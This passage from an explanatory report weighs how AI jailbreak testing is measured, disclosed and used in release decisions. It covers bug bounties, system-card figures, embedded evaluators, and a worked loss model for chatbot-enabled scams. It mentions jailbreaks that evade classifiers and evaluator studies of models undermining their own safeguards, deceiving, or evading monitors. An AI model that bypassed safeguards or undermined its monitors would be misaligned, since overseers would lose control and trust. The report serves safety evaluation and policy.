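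On a shorter timescale, the developer may be able to find and repair each jailbreak before it does much damage, provided somebody reports it and the developer acts on the report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on co-author Gleave's experience of leading FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. According to the article, companies listen to reports, but they dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee to act. A developer that counts on fast repairs should therefore publish how long past repairs took.

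Pre-deployment tests that measure time to repair should also define when a repair is complete. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but a persistent attacker might still get through or change the technique. Time to repair should run until altered versions also stop working, which can take much longer than the first update.

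### What rules and company policies require

Official guidance mostly favours matching the test to the threat. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. For models that pose systemic risks, companies that sign the Code commit to drawing out at least as much of a model's capability in testing as the relevant misusers could. They also commit to checking whether anyone can get around their safeguards, and to giving qualified evaluators adequate access, time and computing budgets. The Code leaves much of the judgement about what is adequate to the company and its regulator.

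The second draft of NIST's guidance on misuse risk, from January 2025, tells developers to identify who might misuse a model and what resources they have, and to use red teams to test the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, also from early 2025, start with a written statement of what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. The developer then collects evidence, plans further tests for after release, and explains why the evidence is enough.

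Company policies use similar terms:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied in May 2025, required red teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Its system card from September 2026 describes a commitment to test models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the findings. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers its obligations under the EU Code and Californian law.
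- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, lists possible evidence that a safeguard is robust. This includes how often red-teamers succeed for the resources they use, and the results of jailbreak bounties. OpenAI also supports outside tests before release, in which independent teams apply their own methods, but treats them as a supplement to its own evaluations.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, requires a safety case before general release once a model reaches a critical level of capability. A company body decides whether the case is adequate.

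None of these documents sets a number of hours or dollars that a safeguard must withstand. Developers could easily meet a fixed number by using slow testers, so leaving it out is defensible. But they can also satisfy a word like "realistic" with very different amounts of work. The smartcard scheme avoids both problems by scoring time together with expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. A regulator could ask AI developers to report these five factors without deciding in advance how much of each is enough.

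### What developers disclose

The system card for Fable 5 gave more detail about effort than most published test results. SC Media summarised the red teaming of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreaks, two that worked on particular tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
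| Attempt by 10a Labs to create ransomware | 20 hours | No success |
| Test of the final version by an unnamed partner | Requests in a single message | No compliance with requests related to cyberattacks |

Some of these null results are much stronger evidence than others. By the 3/n rule, after 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as one every 333 hours for people like the bounty's participants. After the 20-hour test, it could be as high as one every six hours and forty minutes. A system that takes an expert seven hours to break on average would get through a 20-hour test unbroken about 6% of the time. 10a Labs also attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with Fable's safeguards added. Readers can't calculate a rate for the private bounty without knowing how many hours went into the 2,000 submissions. The single-message test is weak evidence too, since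 most of the successful human attacks in Li and colleagues' study took several turns.

The summary of the Fable 5.1 card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. The summary doesn't give the hours or attempts behind this claim, though the card has separate sections on internal and external robustness tests. OpenAI reported its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in processor-hours, and nobody has a way to convert between those and Anthropic's 1,000 human hours.

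Reporting attack success rates at several numbers of attempts is more useful than reporting a single rate. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that prompt injection attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would have been about 99%, so a reader with only the single-attempt rate couldn't have worked out the risk from a persistent attacker.

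A system card could also state how much the testers earned in total, as Anthropic's paper on its first bounty did.

Readers also need to know the stopping rule. Suppose a company repairs each jailbreak its testers find and releases the model once they have gone 50 hours without finding another. If the repairs achieve nothing, and testers still find a jailbreak every 50 hours on average, they have a 37% chance of finding none in any given 50 hours. They would reach their first 50-hour stretch without a jailbreak after an average of only 86 hours of testing. The company could then truthfully report 50 hours without a jailbreak, even though the system was as weak as when testing began. Reporting the total testing hours and every jailbreak found would prevent this.

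### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six METR employees at Anthropic can use internal tools, company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

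OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two have published fairly detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six people | Six weeks |
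| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their own safeguards | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

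Most of this work concerns whether models misbehave on their own, rather than whether outsiders can jailbreak them. METR's stress test of one of OpenAI's monitors is an exception, and the two organisations plan a further assessment. The agreements still set precedents for red teaming, because their terms determine how much effort an evaluator can make and how much of that effort readers will hear about.

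Apollo's six people could work about 3,400 hours in four months, assuming each works 1,700 hours a year. That is less than the estimated total for Anthropic's first bounty, but the bounty's participants, unlike Apollo's team, couldn't look at training data or question the engineers. Apollo's team may therefore find far more per hour. This access can also make a test unlike a real attack, so an evaluator would have to report which findings depended on it.

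The companies still control much of the work. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. A red team that finds no successful attack should report the same information, so that readers can tell whether the testers ran out of ideas or weren't allowed to try more. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce, which removes one reason to please the company. Another remains, because the two intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, for which OpenAI will have to agree to broader access.

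In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also considers Altman's commitment unmet.

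Even broad access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

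*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak method for a while, but not to withhold the testers' hours, experience, pay and number of attempts.

### From a test result to a release decision

A developer can use all three approaches in one decision. It would hire the best attackers it can find to measure how long they take to break the system, adjust the result for the attackers it expects, and ask how much harm those attackers could do before it repairs each flaw.

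Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that could help people run scams. It has decided to accept no more than $1 million a year in additional losses to victims. Its expert testers work for 200 hours and find four universal jailbreaks, one every 50 hours on average. The company repairs each one as they go, but the testers keep finding new ones at the same rate. It then makes these assumptions:

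- Typical attackers are ten times slower than the testers, so they need 500 hours per jailbreak.
- In a year, 200 people will spend 20 hours each trying. That is 4,000 hours, enough for eight jailbreaks.
- People will use each jailbreak for five scams a day until the company repairs it.
- The company will take ten days to notice and repair each one, which allows 50 scams per jailbreak and 400 a year.
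- Each scam costs its victims $2,000 more than the scammer could have taken without the chatbot.

The expected loss is 400 × $2,000 = $800,000 a year, so the company can release the chatbot. But every assumption is uncertain, so the table varies them one at a time, except for the loss per scam, which stays at $2,000. The range for the testers' break time is the 95% interval for four breaks in 200 hours, and the other ranges are guesses of the kind a company would have to make.

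| Assumption | Main estimate | Range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' average time per break | 50 hours | 183 to 20 hours | $0.2 million to $2 million |
| How much slower attackers are | 10 times | 30 times to no slower | $0.3 million to $8 million |
| Number of attackers | 200 | 50 to 800 | $0.2 million to $3.2 million |
| Time to repair | 10 days | 2 to 60 days | $0.2 million to $4.8 million |
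| Scams per jailbreak per day | 5 | 0.5 to 200 | $0.1 million to $32 million |

Reuse changes the answer most, by a factor of 400. The low figure is for a finder who keeps the jailbreak to herself, and the high figure is for a jailbreak that someone posts on a popular forum.

The company would probably notice a posted jailbreak sooner, which limits the damage. Suppose it repairs posted jailbreaks in two days and private ones in 60 days. A posted jailbreak then leads to 400 scams and a private one to 30. At eight jailbreaks a year, the company stays within its limit only if finders post fewer than about one in eleven. No test before release can measure that share. If finders posted all eight, the company would have to repair each within seven and a half hours to stay within the limit.

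More testing might not settle whether the expected loss is within the limit. If the testers worked for 2,000 hours and found 40 jailbreaks, the interval for their break time would narrow to between 37 and 70 hours. With the other main estimates unchanged, the expected loss would be between about $0.6 million and $1.1 million, a range that still includes the limit. The company might learn more by spending some of the money for extra testing on watching forums and practising repairs.

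Finding no jailbreaks in 200 hours wouldn't have ruled out a large loss either. The 95% upper bound on the testers' break rate would have been one per 67 hours. Under the other assumptions, that means up to six jailbreaks a year and a loss of up to $600,000, not far below the original estimate.

Relying on the attackers' average skill can also be misleading. If just ten of the 200 were as good as the testers, those ten would together find four jailbreaks a year, and the other 190 would together find 7.6. The expected loss would rise to $1.16 million, and the company would have to delay the release or improve its safeguards.

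If a single use of a jailbreak could be disastrous, as with a biological weapon, repairing it after its first use is too late, so the company has to limit how many jailbreaks attackers find. Suppose it will accept the same attackers finding one a century. Finding one would then have to take an expert 40,000 hours on average, and the company could support that claim only with 120,000 hours of expert testing that found none, or about 70 people working for a year. If only one in 100 people who found a jailbreak would use it to cause the disaster, 1,200 hours of testing would be enough, provided the other 99 kept it away from anyone who would.
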